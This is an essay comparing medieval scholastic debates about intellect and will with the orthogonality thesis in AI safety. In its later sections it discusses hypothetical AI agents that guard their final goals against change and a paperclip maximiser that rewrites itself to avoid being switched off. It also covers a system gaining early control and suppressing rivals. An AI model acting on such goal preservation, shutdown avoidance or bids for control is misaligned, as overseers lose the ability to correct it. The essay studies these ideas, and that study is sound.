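# Does Greater Intelligence Bring Better Values? Aquinas, Scotus and Ockham on Intellect and Will, and the Orthogonality Thesis

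## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers have long asked whether a more intelligent mind will also have better values, and the question is now debated in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, the theologians Thomas Aquinas, John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham disagreed about the closely related question of whether someone who sees what is good must also want it.

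Suppose a company builds a machine to run a large port and gives it one final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. The goal is to move as many containers as possible each year. The machine plans far better than any person. It forecasts storms, strikes and court rulings, and its training included most of what people have written about ethics. The best plan it finds would force the people of a fishing village off the neighbouring shore, and it works out accurately what they would lose. In one version of the case it then comes to care about the villagers and drops the plan, while in the other it uses what it has worked out to estimate how long they will resist.

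The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, implies that the second machine is possible. Arguments about the thesis often run together four questions that can have different answers:

- (a) Does greater intelligence bring better moral knowledge? The port machine can predict which plans people will call cruel. Whether it also comes to know that they are cruel depends on whether there are moral facts to know, and on whether the skills of a good planner help in finding them.
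- (b) Does moral knowledge bring motivation to act on it? Suppose the machine judges, correctly, that clearing the village would be wrong. That judgement might move it, or might have no more pull on it than its knowledge of the harbour's depth.
- (c) Does greater intelligence lead an agent to revise its final goals? Some motivation is not enough for this. The machine could have a weak preference for sparing the village and still clear it, much as a smoker can want to quit and go on smoking.
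- (d) Do the more intelligent systems that people actually build tend to have better goals? This depends on how developers train and select them, and only evidence can settle it. A yes would leave the orthogonality thesis standing, since the thesis concerns what is possible.

The medieval arguments bear mainly on (b) and (c) and offer nothing on (d). They offer little on (a) because, as Hagedorn (2018) notes in *Thomas Aquinas through the 1350s*, the disputants largely agreed on what the moral truths were and argued over whether those truths could have been different.

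### The scholastic setting

"Scholastic" refers to the teaching of the medieval universities, above all Paris and Oxford. Their theologians shared a textbook, the *Sentences* of Peter Lombard, a twelfth-century collection of authoritative statements by the Church Fathers. By the 1240s, anyone who wanted to become a master of theology had to lecture on it, according to the philosopher Tobias Hoffmann in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*. This is why so much of the argument about the will survives in commentaries on Lombard, many of which depart freely from his text.

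Augustine, who died in 430, was the most authoritative of those Fathers on evil, but his writing on the will can support two different views. He wrote that all people desire happiness with one will, which makes this desire look necessary. He also wrote that we sin and live well by the will, which makes it look open to opposites. Aquinas quotes both remarks and tries to uphold both.

Aristotle's account of action, which Latin theologians began to absorb in the 1220s, made the tension harder to tolerate. As Hoffmann explains the Aristotelian view, our choices necessarily follow our judgements about what is worth choosing, and a bad choice presupposes a faulty judgement. This caused no alarm for some decades, but from the 1260s Aquinas and his contemporary Siger of Brabant followed Aristotle more systematically, and other theologians objected strongly. People do not seem to control what strikes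 them as worth choosing, so the theory appeared to threaten free will. It also appeared to turn sin from a voluntary failure into an involuntary miscalculation. In 1277 the bishop of Paris condemned a number of propositions on the Aristotelian side, and the division deepened.

Aquinas was an Italian Dominican friar, born around 1225. He belonged to the theology faculty at Paris, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998). He wrote most of his ethics between 1268 and 1272, including the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*, which has 303 questions. He died in March 1274, when Scotus was a boy.

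Scotus belonged to the rival Franciscan order and came from the Scottish village of Duns. Scholars long put his birth in 1265 or 1266, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* now favours 1263 or 1264, based on Stephen Dumont's work on his ordination records. He lectured at Oxford in 1298–99 and later at Paris, where he became master of theology. He died at Cologne in November 1308, leaving his main work, the *Ordinatio*, unfinished.

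Ockham, an English Franciscan born in about 1287, began lecturing on the *Sentences* in 1317 and never completed his theology degree at Oxford. In 1324 the papal court summoned him to Avignon to answer an accusation of heresy. He fled the city four years later, and the Church excommunicated him for leaving without permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*, he wrote only on politics from then until his death in 1347. The theological works that contain his views on the will therefore date from a fairly short period, roughly 1317 to 1325.

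### Intellect, will and happiness

All three men used a shared vocabulary, and its words mislead a modern reader because they look familiar.

Intellect is the power to grasp what things are and to judge what is true and what is good. *Thomas Aquinas, St. (c. 1224–1274)*, an encyclopedia entry, distinguishes two ways it works: simple understanding, in which a person knows something just by seeing what it means, and reasoning, in which a person moves step by step from one piece of knowledge to another. Writers on AI usually use "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, whatever the ends are. This report calls that skill instrumental intelligence. The port machine has a great deal of it, but it is far from obvious that the machine has an intellect in the scholastic sense, since nothing in the case so far shows it judging that anything is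 good.

Will is rational appetite, the power to want and choose things that the intellect presents. "Appetite" here means any inclination towards something, and Aquinas describes the will's own movement as such an inclination in *Part 1, Question 82*, of the *Summa Theologiae*. Animals and people also have a sense appetite, which responds to what the senses present. A man who scratches his beard without thinking acts from sense appetite. Hoffmann uses this example for an act that is voluntary, since nobody forces it, but that medieval thinkers would not have attributed to free will. In the later question *Of The Manner In Which The Will Is Moved*, Aquinas holds that the will tends naturally to the good in general and to the last end, the thing for whose sake a person wants everything else.

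That last end is happiness (*beatitudo*), which here means the complete good that leaves nothing further to desire, not a feeling. Aquinas distinguishes two kinds of happiness. Hagedorn explains that naturally acquired virtues direct people to an imperfect happiness in this life, while perfect happiness is heavenly and depends on virtues that God gives.

Happiness therefore plays roughly the role that a final goal plays in discussions of AI. One large difference is that the port's engineers chose the machine's goal and could have chosen another, whereas for Aquinas no human being chooses whether to want happiness, because the inclination comes with having a will. Ockham disagreed, and Pasnau's *Voluntarism and the Self in Piers Plowman* quotes his flat statement that the will "is not naturally inclined to its ultimate end". Much of the disagreement between Aquinas and Ockham on question (c)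 follows from this.

### Intellectualism and voluntarism

Historians divide the parties into intellectualists and voluntarists. Hoffmann defines intellectualism as the theory that explains free agency mainly by reference to the intellect, and voluntarism as the one that explains it mainly by reference to the will. Intellectualists hold that a bad choice involves some failure of thought, such as error, ignorance or inattention, whereas voluntarists hold that it need not begin with a mistake, because the will can depart from what the intellect judges best.

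The Dominican John Quidort put the dispute as a test case, which the article *God’s Will as the Foundation of Morality* (2021) reproduces. A person considers two actions, A and B, and judges by reason that he ought to choose A. According to one opinion, the will cannot then choose B, because a will that could go against reason would not be a rational appetite. According to the other, the will can still choose B, however firm the judgement. The historian Bonnie Kent identifies the first opinion as basically that of Aquinas and the second as the voluntarist one.

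Hoffmann warns that the labels can oversimplify, and some scholars would drop them. He keeps them because the difference in emphasis after Aquinas is marked enough to need a name, but he denies that there were two solid camps. Voluntarists varied a great deal among themselves, and several thinkers took positions in between. The chapter *Intellectualism and voluntarism* (2009) adds that an author can lean toward intellectualism on one point and voluntarism on another, or can treat intellect and will as so intertwined that the labels become useless.

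"Intellectualism" and "voluntarism" are safest as labels for whether a thinker explains free choice mainly through the intellect or mainly through the will. Aquinas fits awkwardly into the cruder version of intellectualism, in which the will merely approves the intellect's judgements, though some of his critics read him that way. Pasnau explains that Aquinas lets the will direct the intellect to go on deliberating or to consider something else, although each such command itself follows an earlier judgement. Voluntarists, for their part, did not think the will chooses blindly. De Wulf, in *History of Medieval Philosophy*, points out that both sides accepted the maxim that nobody wills what they do not know. On Hoffmann's reading, every thinker he studies, including the intellectualists, holds or tacitly concedes that cognition never fully accounts for a free choice.

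Medieval authors held that, strictly speaking, the person acts, by means of intellect and will. They also wrote that the intellect judges and the will chooses, as if each were a small agent, which is a convenient shorthand but should not be taken literally.

### Two conditions of freedom

Both sides assumed that human beings are free, but they disagreed about which power makes them free. Hoffmann distinguishes two conditions that a free act might have to meet.

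The sourcehood condition requires that the agent be the source of the act through intellect and will. Everyone accepted this condition and agreed that it rules out external force, but they interpreted it differently. Some held that the intellect makes willing possible by settling on an object. Others required that the will be the source of the act without the intellect determining it.

The leeway condition requires that the agent have alternatives and be the source of whichever one it takes. Medieval thinkers generally called an act free in a broad sense if it met only the sourcehood condition, and free in a narrow sense if it met both. Most thought that moral responsibility requires both conditions.

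In the broad sense, an agent who cannot do wrong can still be free, and medieval thinkers regarded the inability to sin as freedom in its ideal form. If a machine reliably did what is good and could do nothing else, that alone would not make it unfree in the broad sense, though it would lack freedom in the narrow sense.

### Voluntarism about God's will

"Voluntarism" can also mean theological voluntarism, the doctrine that right and wrong depend on what God wills or commands. That doctrine concerns what makes an act right, whereas voluntarism about choice concerns how an agent comes to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) notes that even an atheist can accept a version of it, by defining sin as an offence against God and concluding that, since there is no God, there are no sins. Such an atheist could hold any theory of human choice.

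The two doctrines are logically independent. A person could believe that theft is wrong only because God forbids it, and also that nobody steals without some error of thought. Another could believe that theft is wrong because of what human beings are, whatever God might command, and also that people steal while fully aware that it is wrong.

Historically, the two doctrines were often held or rejected together, which is how they came to be confused. Aquinas rejected both. He wrote that it is blasphemous to make justice depend simply on God's will, because this implies that God's will does not follow the order of wisdom. Andrew of Neufchateau, a mid-fourteenth-century Franciscan, held that God's will alone settles what is good, and *God's Will as the Foundation of Morality* presents this as an extension to God of the voluntarist view of human beings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's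 *William of Ockham (Occam, c. 1280—c. 1349)* likewise reads Ockham's ethics as a divine command theory and suggests that it can be seen as a consequence of his view of freedom. Even if Ockham's views were connected in this way, it does not follow that either doctrine implies the other.

Scotus is harder to place. He was a voluntarist about choice, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that some moral truths, such as that God is not to be hated, are necessary, so not even God could make them false. On this reading, the rest, including most of the Ten Commandments, depend on God's free decision, though some recent scholars think this overstates his voluntarism. Below, "voluntarism" without an adjective means voluntarism about choice.

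### What the comparison has to earn

The participants in the medieval debate about freedom and sin wanted to know how people control what they do and how God can justly punish them for it. Someone running a port needs to know what the machine will do, not whether it deserves punishment. An argument about whether an agent deserves punishment does not automatically help predict what it will do.

One part of the debate does seem to carry over. Voluntarists complained that if all wrongdoing came from ignorance or mistake, the proper response would be education, not punishment or blame. Blame aside, if a bad choice always involves a failure of thought, then improving an agent's thinking is at least the right kind of remedy. But if an agent can choose badly with nothing wrong in its thinking, more intelligence may leave its choices as bad as before, or make it better at carrying them out. Hoffmann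 calls this disputed possibility "clear-eyed evildoing", which means doing evil while fully aware that it is evil and that it harms oneself. Theologians tested the idea on the case of the fallen angels, who had excellent minds and no bodily passions to cloud them.

The comparison could fail because Aquinas's agent starts with a will that already tends towards the good, while a machine starts with whatever its designers and training put there. Aquinas had theological grounds for his view, since he believed God made the will. An argument that understanding guides such a will to better choices may show nothing about an agent that lacks this inclination.

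The other difficulty is that voluntarism is not a medieval form of the orthogonality thesis, although both separate knowing from wanting. The voluntarists separated them to protect a power of free choice, which the orthogonality thesis does not require. The second port machine might pursue its containers as rigidly as a thermostat holds a temperature, with no capacity to will anything else, and Scotus and Ockham would not have recognised that as a will.

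## The claim that any level of intelligence can serve any final goal

The orthogonality thesis takes its name and usual wording from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without changing its position on the other. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that more or less every point on it represents an agent that could in principle exist.

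Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only instrumental intelligence. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers call an agent rational only if its goals are also reasonable. He wants to forecast what powerful systems would do, and a system with unreasonable goals could still be very powerful.

The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent can hardly be said to have a goal unless the goal connects with whatever produces its decisions, and that connection takes processing power. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself will probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he is claiming only logical possibility. Even someone who knew how to build a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, might find it hard to give it the goal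 they intended.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient, and an agent with that goal could hardly have become intelligent. Others are too unwieldy for any agent to use, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong excludes both kinds and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any remaining goal.

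### Paperclips and future Tuesdays

The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page he edited with others, Yudkowsky responds to the many people who feel that such an intelligent system could not want something so pointless. He imagines aliens who offer humanity a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. They would estimate how many each plan would produce and look for a plan with a high number. They would also grow food, because starving people make no paperclips, and fund research that might later increase production.

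The money explains why people would do this reasoning, but it is not a step in it. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could go through the same steps. It could then take a person apart for raw material without being mistaken about what a person is or how much the person minded. On Yudkowsky's account, it would not be disagreeing with anyone about the worth of a human life either, because it would only be working out which actions lead to more paperclips.

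Bostrom's other example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. If on a Sunday he has to choose between a mild toothache on Wednesday and agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony. He knows exactly how it will feel, and he knows that when Tuesday comes he will care about it as much as anyone would. He might also be an excellent planner, who books all his surgery for Tuesdays and saves money by going without anaesthetic.

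Parfit thought this pattern of concern irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because he needs only the weaker claim that it doesn't make the man unintelligent. The case is in one respect more persuasive than the paperclip example, since the man is otherwise a normal human being who knows what pain is like. If he has gone wrong, the fault lies in what he cares about. A scholastic philosopher could accept Bostrom's claim about instrumental intelligence and still call this a failure of intellect, since intellect in the scholastic sense includes judging what is good. Aristotle had a separate word for the narrower skill, usually translated as "cleverness".

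### If Hume is right, and if he is wrong

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that belief moves someone to act only when combined with a desire. On this view, the port machine could believe that clearing the village is wrong and still have no motive to spare it, unless it also wanted to avoid doing wrong. Hume's theory would answer the objection to the orthogonality thesis that enough intelligence might lead to certain beliefs, which would then produce certain motives.

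Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

- The agent might have some standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate. The port machine's moral beliefs would pull it towards sparing the village, and its desire to move containers would pull harder.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs at all. The machine could be a superb forecaster and never arrive at the belief that clearing the village is wrong.
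- Someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. A theory about how beliefs motivate would then not apply to it.

Bostrom offers each of these as a possibility and does not show that any of them is actual. His thesis is about what is possible, so possibilities are enough. A philosopher who thinks moral knowledge outweighs every other motive would deny the first, and might also rule out the second by arguing that sufficient intelligence always brings moral knowledge.

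Yudkowsky relies on a different remark of Hume's, that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. He needs only part of it, namely that an agent can settle questions of fact, such as whether it is sunny outside, without first settling any question about what is better or worse.

### Three claims that share the name

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), a post written for the effective altruism community, complains that people defend a modest version of the thesis and then draw conclusions that need a much bolder one. It helps to separate three claims:

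- **Possibility.** For almost any final goal, some highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist.
- **No added difficulty.** Such an agent need not be any more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires. This is what Yudkowsky calls the strong form.
- **No correlation.** Among the systems that people actually build, knowing how intelligent one is gives no information about its goals.

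The post describes two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are too small to show much more than that readers disagree, and some respondents may have read "no relationship" as "no logical implication". The difference between the two readings matters a great deal because if goals were unrelated to intelligence, and were in effect drawn at random from an enormous range, a superintelligence would almost certainly be hostile to human interests. The claim that any level of intelligence could in theory be combined with any goal does not support such a conclusion by itself.

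Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is that an agent pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond finding actions that achieve it. He excludes goals that no agent could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. He says the strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by being unable to notice how pointless they are, and if that blindness made it worse at planning.

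### Arguments that such agents are possible

The most general argument is based on the number of possible minds. Human brains are nearly identical in structure, so the range of human characters is a poor guide to what minds in general could be like. Yudkowsky argues that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, and the claim that no possible mind has a given property has that many chances to be false. He grants that this would work equally well for any property, which is also why it cannot settle the matter. Some opponents think that a mind which fully understands the good and does not want it is a contradiction, and no number of possible designs will include a contradictory one.

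AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that earns as much reward as possible, gives a more definite example. Armstrong points out that a designer can plug in any reward signal without changing the rest of the formula. No computer could run AIXI, and even computable versions need absurd amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky acknowledges that one such version, AIXI-tl, can only have goals about its own inputs. It could seek a high reward reading, but it would be hard to adapt it to care about diamonds in the outside world. So AIXI is good evidence that how well an agent plans does not determine what it is rewarded for, but weaker evidence about goals such as making paperclips.

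Armstrong tries to get from ideal agents to real ones with a thought experiment. He imagines a super-agent with unlimited resources and some goal G, which is asked to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G. It would produce the most effective such machine. Armstrong argues that it does not matter that the designer is impossible, because the design is what we were looking for. This seems to prove less than he suggests, since nothing in the thought experiment excludes the possibility that even the most effective machine for pursuing G might be a poor one.

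Armstrong's argument is stronger when he spells out what a sceptic would have to believe. Since a society is itself a system that pursues goals, the sceptic must say that a rich human society, strongly motivated to achieve G, could not do it. Yet people will work hard and skilfully at almost anything if someone pays or threatens them enough. Armstrong imagines putting both the threat and the worker into one program, in which a simple component measures progress towards G and punishes a much cleverer component when progress is slow. The whole program then pursues G with the cleverness of the second component.

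For machines beyond human level, he uses an "oracle", a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. An ordinary AI with goal G could ask the oracle about each available action and pick the one that does most for G. Together they would behave like a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must therefore deny that oracles are possible. This is perhaps the best argument in the paper, but it assumes that a system can predict well without having values of its own that shape its predictions, which some critics deny.

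Armstrong thinks these arguments are strong evidence against the idea that all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that the arguments are weaker against the milder idea that there are some goals a superintelligence could not have. He also admits that, for machines people could build, the arguments make his thesis more likely but do not prove it.

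### Why an agent would protect its goals

Question (c) from the previous section is whether a paperclip maximiser would give up its goal as it grew more intelligent. Bostrom argues that it would usually have reason to prevent such a change, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent drops its intermediate aims whenever it learns of better ones.

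Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees that taking it would lead him to kill people, and he does not want people killed. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to rewrite itself to promote human welfare would likewise judge the change by its current goal. It would decline because it would foresee fewer paperclips.

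Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it, or because others have preferences about what its goals are. It might already want to become a different kind of agent, such as one that acts from compassion. It might also discard part of a goal if that part is too unlikely ever to matter to justify the storage it takes up. He observes that people are often willing to let their values change. Someone who does not much like children might decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

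Goal-content integrity supports the claim that better reasoning alone gives an agent no motive to replace its final goal. Because it presupposes an agent that already has a goal, it doesn't support the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, or the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. An agent with a motive to keep its goal may also be unable to keep it. The agent has to know what its goal is and foresee how a given change would affect it, and a system still in training may be unable to do either. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful system that reflects on itself. This doubt about orthogonality isn't reassuring, because the unstable goals might include the ones that are friendly to humans.

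### Whether goals and beliefs come apart cleanly

The researcher Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form and the opposite view, that goals converge on a single point as intelligence rises. She thinks more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without driving all agents to the same ones. She calls this the obliqueness thesis because, if independence is a right angle and convergence is a straight diagonal line, her view lies at some oblique angle between them.

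One of her arguments concerns consistency. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started with less money. Highly intelligent agents have reason to remove such cycles from their preferences, while simple agents cannot compute fully consistent preferences in a complicated world. So some pairings of goals and intelligence look more natural than others.

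Another concerns the concepts an agent uses to define its goals. An agent that wants to maximise the number of souls in heaven has a problem if it learns that there is no heaven. Taylor expects growing intelligence to bring many smaller shifts of this kind. "Paperclip" is a useful category for creatures that use paper, but a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics might have to decide what counts as one, and its goal would not already determine the answer.

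Taylor also argues that an agent's beliefs and values cannot be told apart from its behaviour alone. Suppose the port machine gives a storm a probability of 1/3. It picks the plan with the highest expected value, which is 1/3 of the plan's value in a storm plus 2/3 of its value in calm weather. A second machine gives the storm a probability of 1/2 but cares half as much about everything that happens in storms. It scores each plan at 1/4 of the first machine's storm value plus 1/2 of the calm value. That is always three-quarters of the first machine's total, so the two machines rank the plans alike. Nobody could tell from their choices which machine had unusual beliefs and which had unusual values. Taylor regards this as weaker than the argument from consistency, and rightly so, because two descriptions can fit the same behaviour even if the machine's designers stored the probabilities and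 the values in separate files.

She has since given a more practical example from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it. An agent rewarded only for finishing the game Minecraft generally fails to learn. One rewarded for exploring and gathering resources is much more likely to finish, even though doing so earns it no reward. So with this method, some goals produce more capable agents than others. Similarly, *orthogonality is expensive*, another forum post, argues that a design that would serve any goal equally well needs more resources than an agent built for one goal, which can ignore everything irrelevant to that goal.

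These points count against the view that a builder can give an intelligent system any goal without any trade-off. They mostly leave open the possibility that any level of intelligence could serve any goal, although Taylor thinks the argument from consistency puts even that in some doubt. They also give no reason to think that values improve with intelligence, and Taylor says explicitly that obliqueness does not imply that superintelligences would be good.

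### Knowledge and values that evolved together

Heylighen (2026) extends the objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both serve survival. An unpleasant taste, for example, is both a dislike and a prediction that the food will make the animal ill. He also argues that values select what deserves attention, and that a thinker without them would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms.

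Heylighen concludes that an intelligence with one overriding goal and no other values could not cope with the real world. He argues that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, avoid this problem because they learn human values as they learn from human writing what is plausible in a given context. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, he says, will never propose human flesh as a raw material.

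Heylighen is probably right that no real agent can do without filters, but it is less clear that the filters have to be moral. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10^88 sequences because they have learned which positions tend to lead to a win, and their filters serve only the goal of winning. The port machine could learn in the same way which facts matter for moving containers. Heylighen anticipates this objection and argues that such shortcuts work only within a narrow field. That may be so, but he would need evidence that a broad set of shortcuts brings concern for other people.

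He holds that language models have no goals of their own and take their goals from users. If so, they are not agents with final goals in Bostrom's sense and cannot be counterexamples to a claim about such agents.

### Selection and competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace posted in April 2026, concedes outright that any level of intelligence could serve any final goal. It disputes the expectation that a system which improves itself and competes with others will stay attached to a trivial goal it picked up in training. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace argues that such a goal is a burden, because the agent has to keep translating "paperclip" into each new understanding of the world and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that value intelligence and freedom of action for their own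 sake do not have this burden, so over time they should win. Lumpenspace compares this to human history, in which an urge to explore the next valley grew into a project to map the cosmic microwave background.

In the comments, one reader noted that ants do extremely well by fitting their surroundings closely, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete very intelligent ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with us for control of the future and that we could change their environment at will. Another reader argued that a new picture of the world need not disturb a person's values, since physics students do not change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. A third answered that losing belief in God can disturb a person's values a great deal. The most damaging reply was that people who worry about AI already think it is hard to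 preserve a goal through self-improvement. That is one of their main reasons for worry, since the difficulty threatens good goals as much as silly ones.

Lumpenspace says the central uncertainty is lock-in. Selection requires rivals and time, and a system that gained control early could suppress its competitors before its goal put it at a disadvantage. Lumpenspace answers that keeping such control would itself take endless intelligence. This is plausible, but it does not show that the system would have to give up its goal to supply that intelligence.

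Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a different way for competition to change goals. (An AGI is an AI with general abilities, and a utility function is a numerical statement of what an agent wants.) In their example, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes, because it calculates that this will produce more paperclips than being switched off would. Such a change serves the original goal only if others can affect the agent's prospects and can at least partly see its goals.

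On this argument, how much an agent changes its goal depends on how strong the other agents around it are. An agent far stronger than all others has no need to change, so the thesis holds in full for it. An agent with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes, and a more intelligent one will understand better which changes would benefit it. Among many evenly matched agents that are barely surviving, each has to give up a little more of its original goal to stay attractive as an ally, until nearly all of them want almost the same things.

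Miller and colleagues grant that their cases could equally count against goal-content integrity, and that seems the more natural way to describe them. Bostrom had already listed the wish to be trusted among his exceptions to it, and every step in the story begins as a means to more paperclips. The resulting goals need not be kind, either. An agent might make itself unable to accept less than 80 per cent of any bargain. In another case, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies and rewrites itself to hate green paperclips, so that the enemies will make as many green paperclips as they can.

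### Goals in the systems people build

The claim that intelligence and final goals are uncorrelated has the least support, and the main papers do not argue for it. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values, so he expects some goals to be more likely than others. He also suggests that a machine's goals can be predicted from its designers' goals, if the designers are competent enough to install the goals they intend.

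*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gives further reasons why intelligence and acceptable goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want systems that people can live with, and giving a system such goals may not be much harder than giving it others. Copying evolved brains may be the easiest route to high intelligence, and the copies would inherit something like human motives. A system may also have to acquire some real sense of responsibility to model social life well. The post does not estimate how likely any of these is, and arguments about what minds are possible cannot provide an estimate. Armstrong concludes only that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals and that developers will have to work at giving a machine the goals they value.

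## Aquinas on how understanding moves the will

Where Bostrom and Armstrong allow an intelligent agent almost any final goal, Aquinas thought that every creature with an intellect has the same one, its own complete good. He also thought that people who have this goal can choose badly. Both claims come from one argument, most of which appears in New Advent's *Question 82. The will*, an online translation of part of the *Summa Theologiae*:

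1. The will is an appetite for the good as the intellect understands it.
2. It therefore tends to nothing except under the aspect of the good.
3. It holds to happiness of necessity, as the intellect holds to first principles.
4. Everything else that people want in this life either lacks some good or has no evident link to happiness, so nothing else compels the will.

### The will and its object

Hoffmann and Michon (2017), in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, describe a person with gluten intolerance who craves beer but also has a rational desire to avoid it. Only the desire to avoid it belongs to the will, because it depends on understanding what beer would do to the person.

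Understanding does not always produce a wish, however. An animal that pictures something does not want or fear it until it seems helpful or harmful. In the same way, Aquinas holds in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition) that grasping a truth does not move the will unless the person also grasps something as good and desirable. The port machine's forecast of what the villagers would lose is such a truth. Even if the machine had a will, the forecast would not move it to spare them until their loss also appeared bad. Hume could agree with this, since he too denied that factual belief alone moves anyone. He and Aquinas differ over the judgement that something is good, which for Aquinas engages a desire for the good that every will already has.

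In the second premise, "good" covers anything worth wanting in some respect, including pleasure, health and usefulness, and it need only seem good. The premise therefore doesn't claim that people always aim at what is morally right. Aquinas writes that a person settles by reason on willing this or that, "which is true or apparent good". In an example from Hoffmann and Michon, an alcoholic may think that heavy drinking is good and abstinence bad. The premise allows for this, but it rules out wanting something bad purely because it is bad.

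The third premise seems to threaten freedom, since people who cannot help wanting happiness may not want it freely. Aquinas answers that "necessary" can mean three things. A triangle's angles necessarily add up to two right angles because of what a triangle is. A ship is necessary for someone who wants to cross the sea, because there is no other way over. A prisoner whom guards drag away necessarily goes where they take him. Only this last kind of necessity conflicts with willing, because to will something is to incline towards it from within, and force works against an inclination. The desire for happiness is necessary in the first sense, because it comes from the nature of the thing that has it.

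Aquinas argues that this desire is necessary by comparing wanting to proof. A proof has to start from something people accept without proof, and a chain of wanting has to start from something a person wants without having chosen it. He says that people choose means, not the ultimate end.

Taken alone, this shows only that each agent wants something it did not choose, which would also be true of a paperclip maximiser. To conclude that everyone wants happiness, Aquinas also needs the first premise, read as the claim that the will's object is good in general rather than some particular good. Only happiness, which he understands as the complete good, could fully satisfy such an appetite.

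Aquinas says that people also naturally want a few particular things, including staying alive and knowing the truth. This seems to conflict with his claim that no particular good compels the will. Bowlin (1998), in *Psychology and Theodicy in Aquinas*, resolves the conflict by distinguishing simple wanting from intending, which means setting out to get something by some particular means. Everyone wants health, but a person may not pursue it because they prefer something else today or don't know how to get well. On this reading, people can choose which basic goods to pursue even though they cannot choose which ones attract them.

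Bowlin adds that people who reconsider one end always rely on other ends that stay in place, since otherwise they would have no reason to revise it one way rather than another. This bears on whether greater intelligence leads an agent to revise its goals. Bostrom's agent judges any change to its goal by that goal alone. Aquinas's agent wants several basic goods and also a complete good that none of them amounts to, so it has a standard for criticizing whatever it is currently pursuing.

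### Why no ordinary good compels

Aquinas explains the fourth premise by comparing the will with sight. A person sometimes sees and sometimes does not, and sometimes sees white and sometimes black. Aquinas uses "exercise" for whether a power acts at all, and "specification" for which object it acts towards.

New Advent's *Question 10. The manner in which the will is moved* compares how good moves the will with how colour moves sight. If something coloured all over is in front of a person whose eyes are open, they must see it, though they can still turn away, which is a matter of exercise. If it is coloured only in some parts, even someone facing it need not see it, because they might be looking at a part with no colour. Similarly, if something is good from every point of view, a person who wills anything about it must will it and cannot will its opposite. If it is good only in some respects,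 the person can attend to what it lacks and set it aside.

Nearly everything that people choose between is good in some respects and not in others. Aquinas's example in *De malo*, a set of disputed questions on evil, is that what is good for health may not be good for pleasure. Someone who rightly concludes that she ought to give up sweets for her health can still think about how much she would enjoy them. Lacking any particular good counts as a respect in which a thing is not good, so a person can always find some such respect in an ordinary object.

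Happiness is the exception, but even happiness does not compel the will to act. Aquinas says that people can refrain from thinking of any object, and so from actually willing it. A busy person can go all afternoon without thinking about happiness, but if she does consider it, she cannot want misery instead.

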